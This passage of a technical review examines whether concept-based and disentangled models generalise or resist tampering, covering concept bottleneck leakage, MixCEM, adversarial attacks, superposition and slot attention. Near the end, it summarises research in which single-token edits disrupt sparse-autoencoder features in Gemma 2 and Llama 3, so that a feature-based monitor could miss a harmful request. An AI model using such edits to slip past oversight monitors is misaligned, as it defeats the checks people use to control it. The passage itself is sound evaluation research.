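The best concept model, a concept embedding model (CEM), reached 45.7%. A CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The table compares it with some of the other models. The last column shows agreement with the majority-vote marks on ordinary CUB photographs.

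| Model | Detects the new attribute | Still predicts the old attribute | Agrees with the marks on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, one network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The independent and joint models predicted the attribute that was no longer there more often than the visible one. This would be expected if a model recognised a Blue Jay and filled in the bird's usual description. Their scores on ordinary photographs also suggest this, because the models agreed with the marks far more often than people did, even though many of the marks describe features that are out of view.

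The case against the CEM is weaker. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, but a model can score that low simply by answering "absent" too often. The model with one network per concept answered "absent" almost every time, and it still scored 79.4% on ordinary photographs because most birds lack most of the attributes. The CEM stopped reporting the old attribute 87.2% of the time, and its two success rates average about 66%, compared with 46% for the independent model and 44% for the joint one. It had evidently learned something about the attributes themselves, though much less than people know.

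The majority-vote marks don't explain the whole failure either. When Bader and colleagues trained the independent model on the original marks for each photograph, it predicted the old attribute less often (26.4%) but also detected the new one less often (32.8%).

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, whose much broader training helped only partly. The models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as all the possible crown colours. The best model picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% expected by chance and 92.4% for people. These models also picked the old attribute two to three times as often as chance would predict.

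Some of the errors may come from the images being synthetic. But that would not explain why the ordinary bottleneck models favoured the old attribute over the new one, and the selection process had kept only images in which another AI model could easily detect the changed attribute.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

If bottleneck models partly infer concepts from the species, they should be more accurate than the visible concepts alone allow. Saralajew and colleagues estimated that limit by having a classifier predict the species from the annotators' concept labels for each photograph. The classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models are right more than 70% of the time.

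The 37.5% figure is only an approximate ceiling, because the crowd workers made mistakes and yes-or-no marks leave out shades of colour that a network could legitimately use. Still, a gap of more than 30 points needs explaining, and Saralajew and colleagues looked for the cause by restricting the input to each detector.

They trained their detectors only on concept marks, then froze the concept scores and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the species from them. Accuracy was 72% when the detectors could see the whole bird. It was 43% when each score had to come from a patch 33 pixels wide, close to the accuracy obtained from the annotators' marks. With patches of 17 and 9 pixels, it fell to 32% and 16%. Very small patches also hide real evidence of the concepts, such as the shape of a wing, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8% with the whole bird to 76.2% with 9-pixel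 patches. But at 33 pixels concept accuracy was still 90.4%, so most of the lost information about species probably had little to do with the named concepts.

Even a detector limited to small patches could respond to the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked where each score was highest. After training on the majority-vote marks, the peak was near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The models were often using the head, which is distinctive, to predict the colour of the belly or wings. Training on the marks for each photograph instead brought the figures closer together, at 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

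They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In a CEM, whose concept scores run from 0 to 1, this lowered the relevant score by only 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. But blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so evidence from that part was reaching the answer without passing through the score that a person would check.

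None of these tests involves new data, but they help explain the failures on new data. A detector that uses the head to predict wing colour is accurate as long as the two occur together. The altered birds in *SUB* break that kind of link.

### How extra information gets through

The evidence that bypasses the CEM's concept scores is a form of information leakage. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that soft concepts can also leak information through the scores themselves. Suppose a model gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

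In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models on the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' study, using only one of the ten clinical concepts in each model. The models predicted an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave a typical error (the root mean square) of between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Their single concept score must therefore have carried information about the grade beyond the concept it was named after.

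Independent and sequential training allowed far less of this, and most of the one-concept models trained in these ways had errors close to those obtained from the true concept. But independent training does not guarantee that a detector uses the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced each score in the bird models, and found that the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird under both joint and independent training. They warned that such maps may not suit concept models, but Saralajew and colleagues later found similar problems by blurring parts of the bird.

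Leakage clearly weakens the interpretability claim, but its effect on robustness is less clear. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds, the joint and independent models had the same error, which suggests that leakage doesn't always make models fragile. However, the joint model had a lower error on ordinary photographs, so it may have lost more accuracy.

Some leakage is deliberate. A bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts cannot be very accurate, so designers often let other information bypass the concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) kept only a quarter of the bird concepts in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a plain bottleneck model reached 56.5% accuracy. A CEM, whose longer representations have room for unnamed information, reached 74.4%, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary network.

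### When expert corrections stop helping

Such a route causes a problem when a person tries to correct the model on unfamiliar data. For example, a model may miss a bird's red wings in a noisy photograph, and an expert who can still see them corrects the model's score for that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that in many recent models, including CEMs, the correction helps much less than it should, even though this ought to be an ideal use of named concepts. They called this failure leakage poisoning.

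1. For each photograph, the model computes two lists of numbers for "red wings", one for use if the concept is present and one for use if it is absent.
2. During training, both lists come to include other information about the photograph that helps to identify the species.
3. Noise in a new photograph distorts this extra information, so both lists look unlike anything the second stage met in training.
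4. The expert marks the red wings as present, and the model switches to the "present" list.
5. That list also came from the noisy photograph, so the distorted information is still in it. The second stage can get the species wrong even after the expert has corrected every concept.

A plain bottleneck model avoids this problem because it keeps only one number for each concept, and a correction replaces that number. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared several designs on clean photographs and on photographs with up to 10% of the colour values set to their minimum or maximum. A simulated expert corrected groups of related concepts in random order. The table shows the accuracy of a plain bottleneck model and of one that can also use the image directly to predict the species.

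| Concept groups corrected | Plain, clean | Plain, noisy | Side route, clean | Side route, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Before any concepts were corrected, both models did very badly on noisy photographs. Once every concept was corrected, the plain model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but the model with a side route still got half of the noisy ones wrong.

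The plain model's 98% is less impressive than it looks, because once the expert has filled in all 112 concepts, the model no longer uses the photograph and only has to look up which species has that pattern of marks. In practice, an expert would rarely have the patience for so many corrections. But the comparison shows that a side route can make a model worse at using correct information.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for models after an expert corrects some of their concepts. Such a model should be at least as accurate as a good classifier given only those corrected concepts and not the photograph. If it is less accurate, ignoring the photograph would give better predictions.

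### Closing the side route when the input looks strange

Their repair, MixCEM, keeps the extra information for familiar photographs and tries to drop it for unfamiliar ones. Like a CEM, it has a "present" list and an "absent" list for each concept, but each list now has two parts:

list = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × photograph's part

The fixed part is the same for every photograph. The model estimates a probability p that the concept is present, and H(p) measures the uncertainty of that estimate, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when p is 50%. When p is 99%, the model uses 92% of the photograph's part. At 90% it uses 53%, and at 50% it uses none. Training also requires the model to identify species from the fixed parts alone, given the true concepts, so that it can still work without the photograph's parts.

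On clean bird photographs, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM, scoring 76.5% with the full list of concepts and 74.5% with a quarter of it. It made much better use of corrections than the CEM did on noisy images. In a test on animal images that used only a tenth of the usual concepts, it beat the CEM by up to about 48%. It met the minimum standard in most tests, including some with blurred or shrunken images.

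MixCEM is much less robust without an expert. With the shortened list of bird concepts and 5% noise, its accuracy before any corrections was 29.7%. This was higher than the CEM's 24.1% but about 45 points below MixCEM's own accuracy on clean photographs. The expert must also be able to read the image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that corrections do not always restore MixCEM's full accuracy when concepts are missing from the list.

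The method also assumes that a model becomes uncertain when its input is unfamiliar. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this with noise, but it need not hold for every shift. When they tested TravelingBirds with the full list of concepts, MixCEM did worse on the new backgrounds than a plain bottleneck model when neither was corrected. One possible reason is that the test uses the same types of background as the training data and only reassigns them to different species, so the backgrounds don't make the model uncertain. They suggest instead that fixed representations protect the plain model by blocking information unrelated to the concepts. That cannot be the full explanation, because a hybrid model with a side route also beat MixCEM in this test. With an incomplete list of concepts, MixCEM did best.

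### Adapting the concepts to the new data

Other repairs change the concepts or the weights on them. Choi and colleagues' method, CONDA, adjusts a concept model after deployment. It needs unlabelled images from the new domain but not the original training data. Its three steps correspond to the three ways Choi and colleagues think concepts can fail to transfer.

CONDA first adjusts the concept directions so that the scores for each class resemble those from the original domain. It then adjusts the weights that connect concepts to classes, and finally adds new concept directions in case the original list was incomplete. These steps improved accuracy by up to 28%, which made the concept models about as accurate as classifiers without concepts, and sometimes more accurate. That removes a disadvantage of concept models but is not much evidence that concepts make a model robust. The changes can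 also make the model harder to interpret, because an adjusted direction may no longer match its name and the added directions are unnamed at first.

Zhang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of removing concepts that corruption disturbs. They measured how much each concept's score changed between clean and corrupted copies of the training images, then retrained the final layer on the most stable concepts. On birds, DCBM gained 9.5 percentage points on corrupted images after they cut its list from 1,024 concepts to 256, and it lost only half a point on clean images. The other two models gained 3.2 and 1.8 points. On ImageNet, the gains were between 0.7 and 1.3 points. Random cuts of the same size never helped, so the benefit came from the choice of concepts, not from having fewer.

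These gains support a modest version of the robustness claim, that some concepts transfer better than others and a model should rely on those. But DCBM's accuracy on corrupted bird images was still only about 45% after the cut, compared with 59.1% for the linear classifier that used no concepts.

Sinha and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) also tried to align concepts across domains, so that a concept has a similar representation in each. CBDebug, a 2026 method, uses an expert's feedback to remove spurious concepts. The names help because an expert can remove "beach" from a list of evidence for seabirds but could not do the same with an unnamed activation.

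Several of these methods need data from the new domain. CONDA uses unlabelled images from it, and aligning concepts requires examples from both domains. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only artificially corrupted training images. It worked about equally well when they left one type of corruption out of the selection, so the developer does not have to predict the exact fault, but does need some idea of the general kind of shift. A fair test of any method that uses new data would compare it with an ordinary network adapted to the same images.

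## Do concepts protect a model against deliberate tampering with its inputs?

Two studies of concept bottleneck models seem to conflict. One found that a bottleneck helps a model keep its answer under attack, and the other found that an attacker can easily change the concepts the model predicts.

Both studies used adversarial perturbations, not random noise. Noise usually has to be strong to change a network's answer, but almost any image has some directions in which a tiny change is enough, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

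### Attacks on the answer and attacks on the concepts

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) compared a standard network with joint and sequential bottleneck models on the CUB bird images. Their attacks targeted the final answer and could change each pixel value only up to a set limit. The standard network was the most accurate on clean images and at limits up to 0.001, but the sequential model led at higher limits. At 0.005, the sequential model was 10.7 points more accurate than the standard network and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint model. On handwritten digits, with concepts such as "curved lines", the sequential model led the standard network by only 3.7 points.

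They attribute this to the bottleneck discarding details that don't matter for the label, so a small change to the pixels should have less effect on the output. They write both models as one function applied to the output of another, h(g(x)), but this form doesn't imply that the concept model responds less to its input. They assume, without proving it, that it does because its g has dropped the irrelevant details.

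A narrow layer can't explain the result either, because the standard network had the same architecture, including a layer as narrow as the concept layer. The models differed only in their training. Concept labels alone apparently did little, since the joint model beat the standard network by less than two points. The benefit came from learning the concepts first and not changing them afterward.

Adversarial training, a direct defence that trains a network on perturbed images paired with the correct labels, changed the ranking. After this training, the standard network was about 9% more accurate than the bottleneck models on attacked bird images. It also did better against two kinds of attack not used in the training. A bottleneck may give an undefended model some protection, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

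In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that change the concepts a model predicts but not its final answer. In their knee X-ray example, the attack makes the model predict severe bone spurs while the arthritis grade stays the same. A doctor who trusted the bone spur prediction might prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

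They tested up to 500 images from each dataset, skipping those the model already got wrong. On bird photographs, they erased 66% of the targeted concepts in the joint model and 56% in the sequential one. When an attack both erased and added concepts, only about a fifth of all the concepts in the original and new descriptions appeared in both.

Some of these changes may be smaller than they look, because a bird concept counted as erased once its score fell below 0.5, even if it fell only from 0.51 to 0.49. This may also help explain how the predicted species could stay the same, since the second stage uses the graded scores, some of which may barely have moved. A person who reads only "present" or "absent" would still get a different description of the bird.

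Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because it ties them to the label through spurious correlations. The erasure results fit this explanation, but the X-ray results fit it less well, because the combined attack moved the joint model's concept scores by only 0.57 on average, compared with 1.06 for the sequential model.

Adversarial training also helped. Sinha and colleagues trained models on slightly altered images paired with the original concept labels, using a schedule between sequential and joint training. This cut successful erasures from 59% to 23% on bird images and from 54% to 1% on X-rays.

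The two studies are compatible, because a model can keep its answer while its concepts change. But neither tested how the same model responds to different kinds of image changes.

### Changing an image's code or its concepts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, ran that comparison with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. They added a concept layer partway through the generator, which gave them two ways to alter a picture:

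- A geometric change adds a small amount to the latent code, which alters the picture gradually.
- A semantic change switches some of the generator's concepts from present to absent, or the reverse, before the generator finishes the picture.

They then showed the original and altered pictures to a standard classifier and a concept-based one. Both were built on ResNet-50, and neither had access to the generator's code or concepts. They mainly measured how often each classifier's answer changed. For birds, the generator used 15 concepts.

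Random changes gave the concept-based model no advantage:

| Random change to bird images | Standard model changes its answer | Concept-based model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent code, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The concept-based model was slightly less stable in every case, although only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts, was too easy to show a difference between the models. Even with ten concepts flipped, each model changed only about 6% of its answers.

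Zhang, Hu and colleagues also counted how many of the generator's concepts changed and measured how far the classifier's concept scores moved. The second measure better predicted whether the answer would change. This makes sense if the classifier barely uses some of the concepts, since changing those should have little effect.

The results were different when the changes to the bird images were chosen to do as much damage as possible. The table shows how often each model kept its original answer.

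| Target and size of attack | Standard model | Concept-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts, 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concepts, 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The concept-based model withstood attacks on the latent code better and attacks on the concepts worse, but not all of these gaps are reliable. Every figure is a multiple of half a percent, which would be consistent with a test on 200 images. With that many images, the standard error of a difference could be almost five points, so the three-point gap in the last row is weak evidence of a real difference. The 15.5-point gap in the second row is much stronger evidence.

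Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new way to attack the model. The second claim is doubtful because the attacker changed the generator's concepts, not the classifier's, and both classifiers received only pictures. A simpler explanation is that a model that decides through concepts responds more strongly when the concepts in a picture change.

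A model should sometimes change its answer when its input is altered. In these tests, the "correct" answer was the one both classifiers gave to the original picture, so the tests measure stability, which is not always the same as accuracy. If a semantic change turns a bird's black wings red, a different species may be the better answer. The same problem affects large changes to the latent code, which altered about four of the 15 concepts at the highest setting.

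Zhang, Hu and colleagues sought a guarantee through randomized smoothing, in which a model classifies many randomly altered versions of an image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the vote. Voting helped both models in every attack in the table. But for birds, the guarantee covered fewer than 0.01 concept flips on average, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one flip.

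### Similar classes and longer concept lists

The different results on the birds and RIVAL-10 suggest that the task matters as well as the model. To test this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues added ten classes to RIVAL-10, either similar to the original ten or very different from them.

When the classes were dissimilar, random changes of size 0.3 to the latent code altered fewer than 1% of either model's answers. When the classes were similar, these changes altered 8.0% of the standard model's answers and 6.1% of the concept-based model's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues infer that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar, provided the concepts are well chosen.

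Their other results don't support such a general rule. When they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the same test with similar classes changed 6.7% of the standard model's answers and 10.0% of the concept-based model's. The concept-based model was also slightly less stable under random changes on the 200 bird species, which are very alike. Similar classes clearly make answers easier to change, but whether concepts then help seems to depend on the network.

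Adding concepts did not consistently make the model more or less robust either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a language model to extend the RIVAL-10 list from 18 concepts to 27 and then 36. With ten concepts flipped, the concept-based model changed 5.7%, 9.3% and 3.1% of its answers respectively, and the standard model's figures were within half a percentage point of these. The comparison is uneven, because ten flips alter more than half of an 18-concept list but little more than a quarter of a 36-concept one.

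A longer list of concepts did help with DenseNet-161 and ten dissimilar classes added. At five flips and 18 concepts, the concept-based model changed 7.1% of its answers, against 5.3% for the standard model. With 27 concepts it changed only 2.0%, against 4.1%. When Rasheed and colleagues added concepts to their digit models, the joint model's accuracy under attack rose sharply at four extra concepts and then fluctuated. The choice of concepts probably matters more than their number.

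All the images in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' tests came from generators, and real photographs may behave differently. They also added their concept layers to networks that were already trained, whereas the Rasheed and Sinha teams trained the networks themselves to predict concepts. Rasheed and colleagues' result depended on sequential training, so the newer tests cannot confirm or overturn it.

### Does robustness make a model easier to read?

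Making a model more robust could also help it learn concepts. Adversarial training doesn't explicitly use concepts, but it seems to produce features that people find easier to understand.

According to Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained image models have neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. Tsipras and colleagues reported the same year that a robust model's gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the output, line up with parts of the image that mean something to a person.

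Training might have this effect because a network trained on perturbed images cannot depend on faint patterns that a tiny change can erase or reverse. The patterns that remain are more likely to be ones that people can see. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still treated the idea that robust models are more readable as needing confirmation. Even if the features of robust models are easier to understand, that doesn't establish that an explanation based on them is faithful, or that a person could use it to correct the model.

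### When features share directions

A more recent theory gives unreadable features and adversarial vulnerability a common cause. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, but the features interfere. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction scaled to length 1, a reading along the direction of feature j gives

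aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features.

Suppose the direction for "red wings" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. If three of those features are fully present in an ordinary photograph, they add 0.3 to the "red wings" reading, and the network can learn to ignore an error of that size. Now suppose an attacker can raise every feature by 0.05. This raises the "red wings" reading by 0.05 directly and by a further 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 through the overlaps, so many negligible changes add up to a large one.

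In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to tampered inputs. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in their small artificial networks, but they hesitated to say how much of it superposition explains in practice.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped temporarily when features were arranged in opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they examined closely, the one trained normally had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

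Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a realistic image network, ResNet18, more robust reduced its superposition. They couldn't test the reverse, because nobody knew how to control the network's superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different levels of adversarial training. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its activations from a fixed number of features. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may have varied in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to rebuild.

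Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether interference between features predicts what an attack will look like. In an artificial task, a network had to compress its input through a narrow layer and then pick the class with the most evidence. The theory predicts the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and the attacks they found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had one dimension per class, the overlaps disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

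The theory may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Networks trained on data with strong correlations arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied and only 5% transferred.

In image classifiers, the evidence is more limited. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also reduced the evidence for "horse" and increased it for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues compared such side effects with the overlaps between classes. For a ten-class task, the correlation was 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where classes overlapped little, so interference cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make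 a model vulnerable but has not been shown to be necessary.

A concept bottleneck gives each concept its own number, which prevents overlap between concepts in that layer, but superposition can still occur in the earlier layers that detect the concepts. In a bird model that predicts 200 species from 112 concept scores, the species also have to share directions, because at most 112 directions can be at right angles to one another.

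### Small changes to a text

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features of sparse autoencoders are easy to disturb, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features in superposition. They changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in short texts such as news headlines and harmful requests, then checked which features remained among the most active in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

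A single well-chosen token often left only 20% to 30% of the original top features in place. Other attacks nearly doubled a text's overlap with an unrelated text, though from a low starting point. Attacks on individual features could switch off about 90% of the features they targeted. A monitoring system that relied on such features could therefore mistake a harmful request for something else. Li and colleagues warn against using these features for oversight without further processing.

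Even without an attack, replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the top features on average. Some of that change may be legitimate, because a feature can represent one particular word. The individually selected features switched on or off only under deliberate attack, never after a synonym replacement.

The language models themselves seemed to be affected much less. Li and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to detect broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The broad concept was evidently still present in the activations, even though the autoencoder's features for them had changed. But the attacks targeted those features, so the result does not show how well probes would withstand attacks aimed at them.

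## Does organising a model's representation by concept help it generalise?

A model's internal representation can be organised by concept even if the model doesn't have to base its decisions on a named list of concepts. Researchers have tried giving each factor of variation its own coordinate, giving each object its own vector, and training a network to match people's judgements of which things are similar. Each approach has helped with some kinds of new data, but the gains depend heavily on whether the network still recognises the contents of the image.

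### One coordinate for each factor

The usual tool for learning a disentangled representation is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × D

where D measures how far the codes are from independent, normally distributed random numbers. A larger β pushes the coordinates harder towards independence. The hope is that size, position and colour will then each get a coordinate of their own.

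In fact, independence does not guarantee this. Suppose z₁ sets a bird's size and z₂ its wing colour, and both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables a and b are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance. A decoder can recover z₁ and z₂ from them and draw the same birds. Both codes therefore fit the photographs equally well, but in the second a change in size alters both coordinates. No one can tell from unlabelled photographs alone, however many there are, which code is the intended one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent continuous factors, whether or not they are normal.

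The theorem does not rule out that a network's design happens to favour the intended code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They also found no sign that disentangled models needed fewer labelled examples to learn later tasks.

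Pairs of images that differ in only one factor can supply the missing information. If two birds differ only in size, z₁ changes and z₂ does not, whereas a and b both change. Training can therefore reward the code in which fewer coordinates change. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble et al., 2020) used such pairs with simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% scored above 99% on a standard measure of disentanglement, while models trained without pairs remained entangled.

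### Disentangled codes on unfamiliar images

The same study contains some of the best evidence that disentanglement helps. Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 VAEs and fitted predictors to infer the cube's position and other factors from the codes. In one test, they fitted the predictors to images of red cubes and tested them on seven other colours, all of which had appeared in the encoder's training data. The errors were smaller when the code was more disentangled. The effect was strong for predictors built from decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and can ignore the one for colour. It was weaker for neural networks, which can separate mixed coordinates themselves.

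The benefit was weaker when the encoder had not been trained on the test colours, and it was minor at best when the test images were photographs of a real robot. Adding noise to the training images, a technique unrelated to concepts, improved results significantly in both cases. With noise, the models placed the real cube to within 5% on each axis, on average.

Models also struggle with new combinations of familiar factors. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds. A model might train on small hearts and large squares, then be tested on small squares and large hearts. They also tested factor values between and beyond those in the training data. All 17 kinds struggled, and the disentanglement methods did worse overall than networks trained directly to predict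 the factors. Among the disentanglement models, however, the more disentangled ones tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.63).

Schott and colleagues then replaced the encoder with an oracle that supplied a perfectly disentangled code for every test image, and predictions explained at least 99% of the variation. This is expected, because such a code already contains the answers. But it shows that a disentangled code would transfer well if the encoder kept producing one, which the encoder stops doing on unfamiliar images.

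When an object was larger than any in the training data, the models predicted a size closer to the training average but still predicted its other properties fairly accurately. Ordinary networks did this too, so the advantage is not specific to disentanglement.

How much is missing from the training data also matters. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) used simple shapes that vary in five factors. They divided each factor into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and left one combination out of training. Every model could redraw the missing shapes, whether or not its code was disentangled. They then removed all squares on the right half of the image from the training data, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Every model failed to redraw the missing squares. Entangled models drew a blob in the correct place, and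 disentangled ones drew a similar shape that had appeared there in training.

Even a decoder given the true value of every factor could not draw a square on the right. It had not learned how to combine shape and position into a picture. Poor recognition cannot explain the failure, because the decoder did not have to recognise anything.

The encoders fail as well, so the problem isn't limited to drawing, which is harder than what most classifiers have to do. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the codes of highly disentangled models and found that squares on the right landed among the codes for shapes from the training data. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers had to name both the shape and the size of an object from its code. For one common type of VAE, accuracy on new combinations was 0%, 15% and 2% on three datasets,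 on a scale where random guessing scores 0%. The models were accurate on test images chosen at random.

Later work has not settled the question. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear. *GDLAM* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result, using a model that divides a code for robot actions into four blocks. This model had the lowest error on familiar data of the models compared, and its error rose least on unfamiliar data. The comparison was between whole models, so the separate blocks may not be the only reason for the result.

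*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that if a model handles new combinations, each factor must add its own direction to the representation, at right angles to the others. As in Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models, the structure follows from good generalisation. But a model could have the structure on its training data and still lose it on new images, as Montero and colleagues' encoders did.

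### One vector for each object

If a scene contains three birds, a single "wing colour" coordinate cannot record which colour belongs to which bird. Object-centred models avoid this by describing each object separately. In the most common design, slot attention, a small set of vectors called slots compete to represent different parts of the image. The model is trained to reconstruct the image, or another network's representation of it, from all the slots together, so the objects don't need to be labelled.

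*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) tested slots on new combinations of shape, size, material and similar properties. The researchers started with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that describes an image with 256 vectors, and trained a slot model to compress these into seven. Another network then answered questions about the image using either the 256 vectors or the seven. They reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing and trained on progressively fewer of the rest. The table shows accuracy on the reserved objects in CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes.

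| Possible objects included in training | Small reader, DINOv2 | Small reader, slots | Larger reader, DINOv2 | Larger reader, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

With a small reader, slots gave higher accuracy throughout, by up to 12.3 points. The object structure seems to matter, not just the shorter description, because accuracy fell when Kapl and colleagues compressed DINOv2's output into seven vectors by other means. But the larger reader did better without slots when training was diverse, and on the hardest version it did equally well with and without them. These results come from CLEVRTex, the dataset most favourable to slots. On the two other datasets, slots changed the small reader's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points and the larger reader's by between −3.5 and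 +0.4.

Slots therefore help mainly when images, variety or computing power are scarce. A bigger network with enough varied data can often do without them. Variety matters more than the number of images, since nearly every model did at least as well with 16,384 images from the most varied training set as with all 40,000 from the next most varied one.

Perfect object descriptions didn't guarantee generalisation either. Kapl and colleagues gave one reader the true properties of every visible object. It correctly answered almost every question about the held-out CLEVRTex objects after training on 80% of the possible objects, but barely reached 80% accuracy after training on 20%. Since the properties it received were correct, the errors came from how it had learned to use them.

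Unfamiliar backgrounds made little difference in these tests. Separating an object from its surroundings should help more in photographs where the background is a misleading clue, but slots may not be the best way to do it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses existing segmentation networks, which outline the objects in an image, and classifies each object with the background masked out. These networks isolated objects better than slot models did, without extra training. Masking could also make classification more robust to misleading backgrounds, since a bird classifier, for example, cannot rely on a pond that has been removed from its input. This works only if the developer knows that the background is the problem.

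### When the game gets easier

A game-playing agent can identify the right objects and still rely on the wrong clue. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Agents trained on Pong do rely on this clue, including some that receive a list of objects and their positions.

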